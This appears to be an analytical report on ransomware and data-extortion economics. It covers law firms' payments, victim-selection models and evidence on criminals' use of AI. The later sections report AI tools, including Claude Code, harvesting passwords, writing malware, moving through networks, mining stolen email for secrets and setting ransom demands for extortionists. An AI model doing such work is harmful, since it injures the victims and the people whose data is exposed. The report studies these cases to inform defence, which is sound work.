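If Weil really paid within three days, it had little time to find out what the gang had taken, let alone to ask its clients what they wanted. The gang's speed probably helps it get paid. CL0P's later victims had time to discuss the demand with lawyers and response experts, and most decided to ignore it.

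### What the leaked records claim and who has confirmed them

The chats leaked in October 2026 imply a much larger total than the press reports do. In *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, Paganini (2026) puts it at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, a mean of almost $7.7 million per firm. If the three firms above are among the 27 and paid what The Insurer reported, the other 24 paid an average of about $6.7 million.

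Martin's description of the same archive differs somewhat. He counts about 50 organisations, mostly law firms, and roughly $200 million in settlements across the "dozens" marked "gold", the last stage of the gang's sales pipeline. The messages run from August 2025 to September 2026, so the six months cover only part of the archive. "Dozens" could loosely mean 27 firms, and the totals nearly match, but the figures come from the same records, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

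Chainalysis has provided the only independent confirmation of payments. *Leak Exposes Payments to Hacking Group That Has Extorted Law Firms* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the company had already been tracking some of the leaked cryptocurrency addresses, including one tied to a $10 million payment to the gang in mid-2026. This shows that at least part of the archive is real and that the gang can collect eight-figure sums. But $10 million is about 5% of the claimed total, and Chainalysis said it could not vouch for everything in the records.

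The rest, including the number of payers and most of the amounts, depends on the gang's internal accounts. These are more believable than a leak site because a gang has less reason to lie to its own members than to its victims. They could still be wrong, since a "contract" might record what a firm agreed to pay rather than what the gang received. Members also discussed punishing people accused of cheating the group, and whoever leaked the files could have altered them.

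Researchers at the security company Check Point are similarly cautious, saying that the files, "if authentic", show a specialised data-extortion business built on manipulating trust (Palmer, 2026, *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*). The gang begins by choosing organisations and individuals and gathering enough background to make the first contact believable. At least some screening therefore happens before the break-in, unlike in the opportunistic attacks typical in 2023.

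Published accounts of the leak don't report any use of AI. They describe people making phone calls from prepared scripts and recruits visiting offices in person. In February 2026, the leader estimated that only one in ten recruits was usable. The gang may still have used AI, since someone could easily use a chatbot to research a lawyer without mentioning it in a group chat. But a gang can evidently run a campaign like this with human labour. Similarly, Lauren Winchester at the insurer Travelers says in *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (Hinton, 2026) that most ransomware crews haven't needed AI to break in.

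### How many firms refused

Jones Day is the gang's only law-firm victim that the press has clearly reported as refusing to pay. There must be many others. The gang's leak site gives a rough idea of the number, because it should mostly list victims who didn't pay. RansomLook's *Leakeddata*, a tracking page for the site, shows 197 posts in total, 28 of them in the 30 days to late August 2026.

Assuming 27 firms paid in six months, 12% of the victims paid if all 197 posts were refusals from that period, and 49% paid if only the latest 28 were. The first assumption overcounts refusals, and the second almost certainly undercounts them. The range includes both Coveware's 15% rate for data-theft-only cases in mid-2026 and a rate three times as high. The posts also cover other industries, and a victim can refuse without appearing on the site, so even this range is uncertain.

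An older survey by the technology researcher Comparitech, reported in the Law Gazette, found 138 ransomware attacks on the legal sector over six years and only eight known payments, or about 6%. The largest known demand was for $42 million, which a New York firm refused to pay. But firms that pay for silence will try hard to keep the payment secret, and the 27 payments claimed in the leak suggest that such counts may miss many.

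The evidence that law firms pay *more often* than other victims is therefore weak, but there is considerably better evidence that some of them pay *much more*. The leaked amounts, the press reports and the payment that Chainalysis traced all indicate sums far above a typical ransom. "Willingness to pay" in Premise 3 could mean either, and an extortionist doesn't need both. At a 15% payment rate and an average payment of $7.7 million, an attack on a law firm would bring in more than $1.1 million on average.

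### Why law firms paid when CL0P's victims refused

Law firms that are prepared to pay a gang to delete stolen data probably know that it might not do so. They advise other companies on breaches, and the firm that told the gang it had authorised $1 million cited LockBit's broken promises in the same negotiation.

Fiduciary exposure is a better explanation. A company in the Oracle campaign mostly stood to lose its own commercial secrets, while a law firm can lose the secrets of hundreds of clients who chose it partly for its discretion. Reams and colleagues similarly suggest that law firms may be highly motivated to settle quietly to protect their professional standing. This explanation is still an inference about motives.

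But the two campaigns differ in other ways. Companies exposed by a widely reported flaw in Oracle's software share the embarrassment with hundreds of others and can blame the supplier, while a law firm whose own employee let the thief in can't blame anyone else. CL0P also had to divide its attention among many victims, whereas the Silent Ransom Group could harass a few dozen by phone. Either difference could raise payments by law firms, even if their duty to clients had no effect.

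A better test would compare law firms with manufacturers hit in the same CL0P campaign, since both would have faced similar publicity and pressure. Coveware's estimates cover each campaign as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether law firms were the ones still paying. It would also help to know how much the Silent Ransom Group collected from victims outside the legal profession. If insurers and healthcare companies paid as much, the gang's methods would explain the payments better than lawyers' duties do.

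The choice of victims gives only limited support to premise 3. Unit 42 found that gangs that only steal data concentrated on professional services, healthcare and consumer services in 2025, and that 64% of their victims were mid-sized. The first two industries hold other people's secrets. But such attacks on construction companies also rose by 44% in a year, and gangs target builders for their blueprints and bidding data, which are mostly business secrets. Gangs may be looking for any data that seems valuable, and these figures don't show which victims paid.

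### How insurers have responded

Ransom payments have made law firms harder to insure. According to Antipov, gangs rarely used to get $10 million from one big law firm, but such sums became much more common in 2026. The losses fell hardest on insurers that provided the whole first layer of cover. At least one has stopped accepting new law firms, and renewal prices have risen by 10 to 20%. *AI sharpens attacks on law firms* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriting specialists at Amwins warned in November 2026 about small sublimits (lower caps on particular kinds of loss), uncertain cover and verification requirements.

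Kidnap insurers responded to the same problem by bargaining slowly and sharing information. So far, cyber insurers seem to be protecting themselves individually, by charging more, covering less or leaving the market. These measures could still reduce ransoms. If WilmerHale had been covered by a $1 million sublimit instead of a $10 million one, it would have had to find at least $17 million elsewhere, and its partners might have looked harder at what they were buying.

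The change in cover also offers a test of premise 3. If law firms pay mainly because of their exposure to clients, they should keep paying large sums when insurers contribute less. If payments shrink with the cover, much of the firms' apparent willingness to pay depended on insurers' money.

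## The economics of choosing a victim

A gang may not seek out law firms even if an attack on one brings in far more on average than an attack on an ordinary company. Searching for them takes time and money, and a gang that attacks everyone it can reach will hit some of them anyway. Premise 4, that AI makes high-stakes victims cheaper to find and price, matters only if the time and money required were what kept gangs from seeking them out.

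### When an attack is worth making

An attack is worth making if

*p* × *R* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the victim pays, *R* is the ransom and *c* is the cost of the attack, including negotiation and laundering. A gang that spends $20,000 per attack and gets paid one time in ten spends $200,000 for each ransom it collects.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2010) used this kind of accounting to explain why most people escape online crime even if their security is poor. Some attacks, such as spam, cost hardly any more when the attacker adds another million targets, while others require work on each victim. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, which would pay for an hour of minimum-wage labour on each of 386 people.

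Researching victims makes phishing more likely to succeed. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a personalised phishing email, compared with 16% for a generic one. But this 4.5-fold increase can't make up for reaching only 1/900,000 as many people, so an attacker who works on each victim needs victims worth far more than average. Herley concludes that attackers can find such victims only if a few targets hold much of the value and the attacker can see which ones they are.

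Identifying the profitable victims is often the expensive part of an attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who knew customers' dogs' names might get into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang can reach 1,000 organisations and each attack costs $20,000. Fifty of the organisations are high-stakes victims, 40% of which would pay $2 million. The other 950 are ordinary victims, which pay $100,000 if they pay at all. The gang can't tell the two kinds apart from outside, but after breaking in it reads the files and sets its demand to match the victim.

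An attack on a high-stakes victim brings in $800,000 on average, for a profit of $780,000. When 30% of ordinary victims pay, an attack on one brings in $30,000 on average, for a profit of $10,000. Both kinds of attack are profitable on average, so the gang attacks all 1,000 victims, makes $48.5 million, and has no use for research on whom to skip.

Now suppose that only 10% of ordinary victims pay. Each brings in $10,000 on average and costs $20,000, so the gang loses $10,000 on each, or $9.5 million in total. It still makes $39 million from the high-stakes victims, so attacking everyone leaves it with $29.5 million. If it could recognise the high-stakes victims in advance, it would save the $9.5 million. It would have to screen all 1,000 organisations, so perfect screening is worth up to $9,500 per organisation.

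If screening each organisation takes $12,000 worth of a researcher's time, screening costs more than it saves and the gang keeps attacking everyone. If AI cuts the cost to $50 per organisation, screening costs $50,000 in total, and the gang attacks only the 50 high-stakes victims.

But AI might also cut the cost of the attack itself, say to $5,000. The gang would then make an average profit of $5,000 per ordinary victim, even though only 10% pay, and would go back to attacking everyone.

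| Ordinary victims who pay | Cost of an attack | Cost of screening one organisation | Whom the gang attacks | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $20,000 | $12,000 | All 1,000 | $48.5 million |
| 10% | $20,000 | $12,000 | All 1,000 | $29.5 million |
| 10% | $20,000 | $50 | The 50 high-stakes victims | $38.95 million |
| 10% | $5,000 | $50 | All 1,000 | $44.5 million |

An ordinary victim brings in $10,000 on average, so a gang gains from skipping ordinary victims only if an attack costs more than that and it can recognise them cheaply. If an attack costs less, the gang has no reason to skip anyone, even if research is free. AI could therefore concentrate attacks on high-stakes victims by making research cheaper, or spread them by making attacks cheaper. The effect depends on which costs AI has in fact lowered, and by how much.

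### A larger share without more attacks

In the example, cheap screening raises high-stakes victims' share of attacks from 5% to 100% because the gang stops attacking the other 950 victims. It still attacks the same 50 high-stakes victims. A law firm that reads that attackers are "focusing on law firms" may therefore be in no more danger than it was.

Cheap research does put high-stakes victims in more danger if attacking everyone loses money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of worthwhile victims exceeds

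*C* / (*G* + *C*),

where *G* is the profit from a worthwhile victim and *C* is the loss on any other. With a profit of $780,000 and a loss of $10,000, the threshold is about 1.3%, or 13 organisations in 1,000. If only ten were high-stakes victims, attacking everyone would lose $2.1 million. Screening at $12,000 each would cost more than the ten could bring in, so the gang would attack nobody. At $50 each, it would find the ten and attack them.

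High-stakes victims' share of revenue can also rise without any change in whom the gang attacks. If the proportion of ordinary victims who pay falls from 30% to 10%, the share of ransom money from high-stakes victims rises from 58% to 81%, even though the gang is still attacking all 1,000 victims. A rise in that share is therefore poor evidence that gangs are selecting high-stakes victims.

The payment rate is a better clue. In the example, it is 11.5% when the gang attacks everyone and 40% when it attacks only high-stakes victims. If gangs in general had become good at picking victims who pay, payment rates should have risen, unless the gangs also raised their demands.

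The example also shows that refusing to pay doesn't always prevent attacks. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, modelled companies in different industries deciding how much to invest in backups, and asked how far industry-wide investment could deter attackers. A later game-theoretic paper, *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), cites earlier research as showing that coordinated investment can deter them. But if all the ordinary organisations in the example had perfect backups and never paid, a gang that couldn't recognise them would lose $19 million on them, make $39 million from the rest and carry on attacking everyone. The ordinary organisations would be spared only if the high-stakes victims also paid less or the gang knew whom to avoid.

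### Screening makes mistakes

Suppose 50 of 1,000 organisations are high-stakes, and the AI screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 45 high-stakes organisations and 95 ordinary ones, so about 32% of its flags are correct. The share is this low, despite the 10% error rate, because there are 19 ordinary organisations for every high-stakes one.

Attacking only the 140 flagged organisations still earns more, at $34.15 million before the cost of screening, compared with $29.5 million from attacking everyone. The screen is therefore worth $4,650 per organisation screened, about half as much as a perfect one. About 20% of the organisations attacked would pay, so a payment rate that low doesn't rule out that attackers are choosing victims this accurately.

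The 95 false alarms cost the gang only $950,000, while the five high-stakes victims it missed would have brought a profit of $3.9 million. If the screen caught fewer than about 78% of high-stakes victims, the gang would make more by attacking everyone. When a few victims are worth so much more than the rest, it makes sense to accept many wasted attacks to avoid missing them.

Failed attacks matter more when worthwhile targets are rare. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. If one target in ten is worthwhile, the attacker does best by attacking 82% of the worthwhile ones. If one in a hundred is worthwhile, the attacker does best by attacking only 34% of them, because pursuing the rest would mean too many failed attacks. A tenfold drop in worthwhile targets therefore reduces successful attacks 24-fold.

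Herley uses this to explain why email scammers tell implausible stories about Nigerian millions. Most people delete the email, so the scammer spends time only on the few who are gullible enough to reply. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, and that the story may just be the best that inexperienced scammers can manage. This is a fair objection to his explanation of the emails, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

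Extortionists can also let victims select themselves. CL0P did roughly this in its mass thefts by bargaining with whoever replied, which worked until hardly any victims replied. It had little need to research victims beforehand because stealing from one more user of the same software took almost no extra effort.

It is unclear how accurately a gang could screen victims. The example's screen flags high-stakes victims nine times as often as ordinary ones. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives comparable ratios of about 14.5 for mammograms and 7.8 for decisions to remove an appendix, but doctors had decades of experience and millions of cases to learn from. A gang can learn from its own past victims, but its competitors have no reason to share theirs. Herley calls this a Catch-22, because the attacker needs many victims to learn how to find victims. The Silent Ransom Group's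 27 claimed payers in six months are a small sample to learn from. AI can greatly reduce the work of reading about a law firm without improving the gang's estimate of what the firm would pay.

A simple industry label may give a gang much of the benefit of AI screening. Suppose that 40 of the 50 high-stakes victims are law firms, but only 20 of the ordinary organisations are. A gang that attacked every law firm and no other organisation would make $31 million, more than it makes by attacking everyone, and it would need only a directory to find them. The AI screen would add about $3 million to that. So even without AI, a gang could have good reason to specialise in law firms, as the Silent Ransom Group did in 2023.

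Mistakes are also more dangerous for a gang with little money. In the example, an unscreened attack has a 2% chance of leading to a $2 million payment, so a new gang that can afford only ten attacks has an 82% chance of receiving no payment. With the imperfect screen, that chance falls to 25%. An established gang can fund enough attacks for its results to average out, so screening may matter most to newcomers.

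### Setting the ransom

Information about a victim is also useful after the break-in, when the gang has to choose a price. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) starts with a gang that charges every victim the same ransom. Suppose 40% of victims pay a ransom of $300, and handling each payment costs $10. The gang makes an average of $116 per victim attacked. If it raises the ransom to $350 and 30% pay, it makes $102 and should return to $300. If 35% pay, it makes $119 and should try a higher ransom. By experimenting, it can find the most profitable ransom without knowing anything about individual victims.

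The most profitable ransom may be one that most victims refuse to pay. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues surveyed 149 people at the University of Kent about the value of their computer files. The answers implied that a criminal charging every victim the same ransom would earn the most at about £950. Only around 10% would pay, for an average of £99 per victim. At £150, over 40% would pay, but the average would be only about £60.

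This was a small survey about an imaginary attack on individuals, but it raises a problem for the first two premises. Payment rates can fall because gangs charge more. Among Coveware's clients, payments became much larger as they became rarer. To the extent that gangs caused this by raising their prices, the refusals were part of a profitable strategy and gave them no reason to look for different victims. Higher prices can't explain the whole decline, because many companies in CL0P's later campaigns never asked what the gang wanted.

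A gang can earn more by charging victims different amounts, which economists call price discrimination. It might offer a menu, with one price for a decryption key and another for not publishing stolen data, or set prices by a victim's industry or revenue. Ideally, the gang would charge each victim just below the most that victim would pay. In 2017 Hernandez-Castro and colleagues thought such individual pricing was a long way off.

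In the worked example, with 10% of ordinary victims paying, demanding $2 million from every victim would bring in $40 million, all of it from high-stakes victims. Charging each kind of victim the right amount would bring in $49.5 million. Information about victims is therefore still worth something even when attacks are so cheap that the gang attacks everyone. If AI mainly helps gangs set ransoms, the mix of organisations they attack could stay the same while the gap between large and small ransoms widens. But a gang that has already broken in can often read the victim's accounts and insurance policy, so it may not need much outside research to set a price.

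Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also argued that bargaining is against a gang's interest, because if one victim gets a discount, the next will hold out for the same. They expected gangs that refused to negotiate to make more money, and other gangs to copy them.

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines 481 attacks from Dutch police and incident-response records and 237 published negotiation transcripts. Victims paid more often when attackers made a high demand and then discounted it than when they made a low, fixed demand. In the transcripts, LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of about 8%, and 7% of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22% to 41%, and about a third of their victims paid.

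The discounts may not have caused the payments, since victims who keep bargaining may have been more willing to pay from the start. The size of the discount had no clear effect once Meurs and colleagues controlled for the number of messages exchanged. Still, a gang that bargains can learn during the attack what a victim will pay, which makes advance research less valuable.

### What Dutch victims paid

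The same records provide some of the best evidence on which victims pay large ransoms. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, analysed 430 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022 for which they could tell whether the victim had paid and how much. About 28% paid, with a median payment of €35,000 and an average of €431,000.

| Victims | Share who paid | Average payment |
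| --- | --- | --- |
| Insured | 44% | €708,105 |
| Not insured | 24% | €133,016 |
| Data theft confirmed | 40% | €1,231,311 |
| Data theft not confirmed | 25% | €89,407 |

Thirty-five victims whose data the attackers had stolen paid €43 million of the €50 million total. Ransom revenue was thus already highly concentrated before criminals had capable AI tools.

The raw payment rates are misleading because insured victims and victims of data theft also differed in other ways, such as whether they hired an incident-response firm. Meurs and colleagues therefore modelled the decision to pay separately from the amount. After they controlled for other factors, neither insurance nor data theft clearly affected whether victims paid. Among those who did, ransoms were 2.8 times as large when the victim was insured. They were 4.4 times as large when data was stolen, according to the regression results,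 although the abstract gives 5.5.

Revenue mattered less. The regression implies that a company with 1% more revenue paid a ransom about 0.39% larger. The paper's text gives 0.12%, which seems to be the coefficient for the decision to pay. Even at 0.39%, a company with ten times the revenue paid only about two and a half times as much. This supports distinguishing high-stakes victims from large ones.

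The link with data theft is harder to interpret. Stealing data may have let gangs charge more, or gangs may have made the effort to steal from victims who already looked valuable. All of the attacks involved ransomware, so the figures don't show how much gangs would have earned from data theft alone. However, thirteen victims could fully restore their systems from backups and still paid an average of €1.5 million. They had little need for a decryption key, so some of them were probably paying for silence.

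These findings don't help a gang much in choosing victims in advance. A gang usually learns about an insurance policy only after breaking in, and whether to steal data is its own decision. Revenue is easy to look up but is a weak guide to the ransom. In the later study, Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that gangs were more willing to negotiate with higher-revenue victims. Knowing in advance how damaging a victim's files are would help most, but the Dutch records don't measure that.

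### Limited labour

The worked example assumes that the gang can attack all 1,000 organisations. In practice, it may run out of negotiators. In the published transcripts, nobody paid in exchanges of ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid in exchanges of more than 50. Negotiations with Dutch victims lasted 111 hours on average.

Suppose the gang has enough people for only 100 attacks, each still costing $20,000, and 10% of ordinary victims pay. If it picks targets at random, it hits about five high-stakes victims and makes $2.95 million. With perfect screening, it can attack all 50 and make $39 million. Screening is now worth about $36,000 per organisation, so the gang would buy it even at the old price of $12,000.

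A gang with limited labour would still buy research to find high-stakes victims if 30% of ordinary victims paid, or if each attack cost only $5,000, because it could spend the hours a $100,000 ransom takes on a $2 million one. Such gangs therefore have a reason to choose high-stakes victims even if payment rates never fall and AI never makes research cheaper. Cheaper break-ins lead a gang to attack more victims only if it can also negotiate with more of them, perhaps by having AI handle some of the negotiation.

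This makes it puzzling that most attacks in 2023 were opportunistic. One likely reason is that gangs could break into many networks cheaply and screen the victims afterwards, saving their negotiators for the best ones. Another is that nobody could sell them an accurate way to screen victims. Competition also limits selection. Fifty high-stakes victims are too few for more than 120 ransomware brands, and a firm that several gangs have robbed has less reason to pay any one of them.

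### Police attention and better defences

Herley's model of victim selection treats the risk of arrest as negligible, which may be wrong for prominent victims. Suppose each attack on a prominent victim carries a 5% chance of provoking a police operation that costs the gang $20 million. The expected cost is $1 million, more than the $780,000 profit from a high-stakes victim, so the gang should avoid prominent victims. At a 2% chance, the expected cost is $400,000 and the attack is still worth making. The earlier Dutch finding that gangs chose less prominent victims after police disrupted them suggests this risk can change their behaviour. But high-stakes victims don't have to be prominent, so police attention might push gangs from famous firms to obscure ones with equally sensitive files.

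Wealthy organisations may also be harder to break into. Herley writes that "rich does not mean viable", because the attacker still has to get the money out. But the available figures don't suggest that stronger defences outweigh the appeal of a wealthy target. Computer Weekly reports that Tom Meurs's research put the annual risk of a ransomware attack at 1.3% for large Dutch businesses and 0.6% for medium-sized ones. This doesn't prove that gangs prefer large companies, which also have more employees to fool and more machines to attack.

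Suppose the high-stakes victims in the example stop 90% of attacks, and the gang again has enough labour to attack everyone. An attempt on one of them now brings in $80,000 on average, for a profit of $60,000. The gang still does far better than it would attacking an ordinary victim, and attempts would remain profitable until defences stopped 97.5% of them. But all 50 high-stakes victims together now yield only $3 million, which is less than the $9.5 million the gang would lose on ordinary victims, so attacking everyone no longer pays. If screening costs $12,000 per organisation, the gang gives up. If it costs $50, the gang attacks only the 50 well-defended organisations and makes $2.95 million.

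## What AI has changed in finding and pricing victims

AI could make research on victims cheaper, attacks cheaper, or both, so showing that criminals use it doesn't establish premise 4.

Most of the direct evidence comes from criminals who made mistakes. Some left their AI chats on servers open to the internet, and at least one used a commercial AI model whose maker detected the misuse. Careful gangs leave fewer traces, so the known cases probably over-represent newcomers. Security companies, which sell more when customers worry about AI, supplied most of the accounts.

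| Stage | Documented in real extortion | Shown in a laboratory | Conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research before an attack | Scanning for weaknesses, mapping companies | Tailored research on individuals | Ranking organisations by what they would lose |
| The attack | Writing tools and working inside networks, mostly under human direction | Solving the hardest available hacking test | Gangs that need no skilled people |
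| Reading stolen data | Sorting records for use as leverage | Finding one person's secret in half a million emails | Sorting 700 gigabytes an hour |
| Setting the demand | Amounts based on stolen financial records | – | Estimating the most a victim would pay |
| Negotiation | Polished messages, apparently including fake legal advice | – | Bots that profile the people deciding |

### Research before an attack

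GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) cites a finding by Google's threat intelligence team that attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting. For example, they ask the models to map a company's hierarchy or identify its hardware. GuidePoint adds that this research took only modest effort before AI, so AI can't save attackers much work on each victim.

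There is no well-documented case of a gang using AI to pick victims by how much they had to lose. The criminals caught with AI tools were mostly looking for organisations they could get into. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes an affiliate of the Rhysida gang who still chose the targets but used an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for reconnaissance. One search checked hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for a single software flaw and found no confirmed match. A successful search of this kind would find organisations with that flaw regardless of how much they had to lose.

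Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's AI coding tool, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, although the extortionist's standing instructions to the tool included a scheme for prioritising targets. The tool scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results by country and type of technology, not by the sensitivity of the data they held. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, some of which held very sensitive data.

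The same report lists as fraud a case in which a criminal used AI to profile victims from "stealer logs", the passwords and other data that malware collects from infected computers. Access brokers also deal in stolen passwords, so they could use similar profiling to decide which companies are worth the most, but whether they do is conjecture.

An earlier laboratory study of this stage, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI tool that researched people online and wrote each of them a personalised email. Its 101 participants were split into four groups. Of those who got the AI's emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. The AI's research was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

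Criminals have since used AI for much more than the opening email, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that AI could match an expert's research on a person. Working out whether a company would pay for silence is harder, because that depends largely on files outsiders can't see.

### The attack itself

There is far more evidence that AI helps to carry out attacks. In Anthropic's case, Claude Code harvested passwords, moved through networks and wrote malicious software. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that one set of affiliates targeted about 62 organisations. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of those two gangs. The two accounts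 may overlap.

Humans stayed in charge in most of these cases. The Rhysida affiliate told the agent not to test stolen passwords without permission. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack, investigated by Bitdefender in November 2026, that was carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI system working in a loop. It was the first such hybrid attack the company had investigated.

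AI made these attacks cheaper and faster, but not very original. The Rhysida affiliate tried many methods, and those that worked relied on leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw. Britain's NCSC reached a similar conclusion about attacks in general. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks rise since September 2026. It said attackers' costs had fallen because they could combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

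This change may be recent. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering software flaws much faster, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If attacks became much cheaper only in autumn 2026, most of the payment data so far cover the period before the change.

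AI has shown more hacking ability in laboratory tests than criminals have been caught using. In 2025, researchers gave a model the code of 200 little-used browser extensions. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, and 19 of those were, but models at the time couldn't turn such findings into working attacks. By December 2026, two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw for them to find (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). Extortionists who buy resold access to commercial models might soon have similar abilities.

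Still, getting into a network was already cheap. The payments to access brokers that Chainalysis traced in 2025 came to less than 2% of the ransoms it traced. Gangs spent more than this on access, since many break in without a broker, but even free access would save a gang little compared with the ransom it hopes to collect. AI probably saves more on the skilled work that follows a break-in.

### Lone attackers and established gangs

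Two firms that handle many attacks disagree about who benefits from AI. Max Henderson, who runs incident response at Kroll, argues in Hinton (2026), *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, that AI has opened extortion to people working alone. Criminals used to join gangs partly because few of them could write encryption software, which data theft doesn't require. Kroll has worked on more than a dozen attacks by AI agents, all of which began with an automated account that had more access than it needed.

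Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers sees little rush among gangs to adopt fully autonomous attacks, because they can still buy access cheaply and the old methods still work. Travelers counted a record 89 active groups in the second quarter of 2026, which she attributes more to groups splitting and rebranding than to new criminals. Hinton reports that 20 groups listed victims for the first time that quarter, while 21 that had been active the quarter before became inactive.

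Both firms have a commercial interest in what they say. Kroll sells more help if companies believe attacks are at an unprecedented level, and it hasn't yet published its 2026 figures. Travelers pays fewer claims if its customers fix ordinary weaknesses, so it has a reason to emphasise them. Both views could also be true. A lone attacker without a leak site wouldn't appear in Travelers' count, and an established gang could keep buying passwords while newcomers rely on AI.

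If Henderson is right, more extortionists now have a reason to screen victims, because a lone attacker has little time or money to waste on those who won't pay. But he also says attackers simply tell their models to hack a company and take its data, which doesn't suggest careful selection.

### Reading what was stolen

AI helps most clearly with pricing once a gang has the victim's files. The ten groups that leaked the most data took 896 terabytes in the year to March 2026, almost four times the previous year's total, according to figures from the security company Zscaler cited in Hinton. Several averaged more than a terabyte per victim, and no gang has enough people to read that much. Zscaler lists AI-assisted analysis as only one possible reason for the increase.

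Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predicted in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers would use language models to threaten each victim based on that victim's own secrets. They argued that attackers had always had to choose between treating a million victims identically and studying a few closely. A language model removes that choice because it can read everything on every victim's machine.

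To test this, the researchers used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for simple secrets such as passwords. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, but almost a third of its results were false alarms. A language model cost roughly $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer than 5% false alarms.

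They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague. No single message revealed this, so the model had to work out who was the wife and who was the lover from the tone and subjects of many emails. No other model they tried found the affair reliably. Processing all of the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars.

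The affair is a striking example, but one example doesn't show how often the model finds such secrets, and the test doesn't show how many it missed. The emails had also been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have been trained on them. False alarms can be a problem too. In another of the team's tests, a model flagged 210 of a million internet images as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. At about a cent per image, each correct find cost more than $800.

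Carlini and colleagues considered some of these attacks too expensive to scale, but they mostly had individual victims in mind, and the costs look very different when the victim is a company. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to read an email and earns $10 an hour. Reading half a million emails would take almost 4,200 hours and cost about $42,000. If a model did the same work for $4,000, it would cost about a tenth as much, or 1% of a $400,000 ransom. Prices were also falling quickly. GPT-4o mini was more than a hundred times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding passwords.

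Extortionists can also use language models to assess files in languages they can't read. For some languages, including Arabic and Mandarin, the conventional tool found less than a tenth as many passwords as it did in English, while the language model's results varied by only about 6% across languages. A Russian-speaking gang could therefore assess a Japanese hospital's files without hiring a translator.

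Real gangs appear to be increasingly using AI to find valuable information in stolen data, according to Arete (2026), a response firm. GuidePoint's main example is FulcrumSec, a group that only steals data. During one negotiation, it explained how records across a victim's large and complicated databases could be combined into complete customer profiles. GuidePoint infers that a language model did the analysis, because the group had little time and hadn't previously shown such skill. In another case, FulcrumSec claimed to have summarised a victim's data with ChatGPT and charged the cost to an account key stolen from the same victim.

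FulcrumSec received no ransom for its most valuable known haul, files from the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The group said it had used a team of AI agents to study the files, which it claimed could save a competitor three to five years of work, and it demanded $25 million. Novo Nordisk refused, and the group began leaking files in June 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*). AI can help a gang understand what a victim stands to lose, but it can't make the gang's promise to delete the data more believable.

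The price of this kind of analysis may have fallen too. In 2025, DragonForce's analysis service could cost affiliates more than 20% of a ransom. TITAN, a ransomware service that appeared in April 2026, takes only 10% in total and advertises AI that sorts up to 700 gigabytes of stolen documents an hour, as described in Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour* (2026). If the 10% covers the analysis, affiliates would pay less than half of what DragonForce's service could cost. But nobody has independently tested TITAN's system, and its operators have good reason to exaggerate while they are trying to establish a new service.

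### Setting the demand

Anthropic's 2025 case is the clearest example of AI setting a ransom. Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and the demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. It also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from the same files. A reconstructed example estimates the chance of success and lists four options: extorting the organisation, selling the data, threatening its major donors one by one, or combining these.

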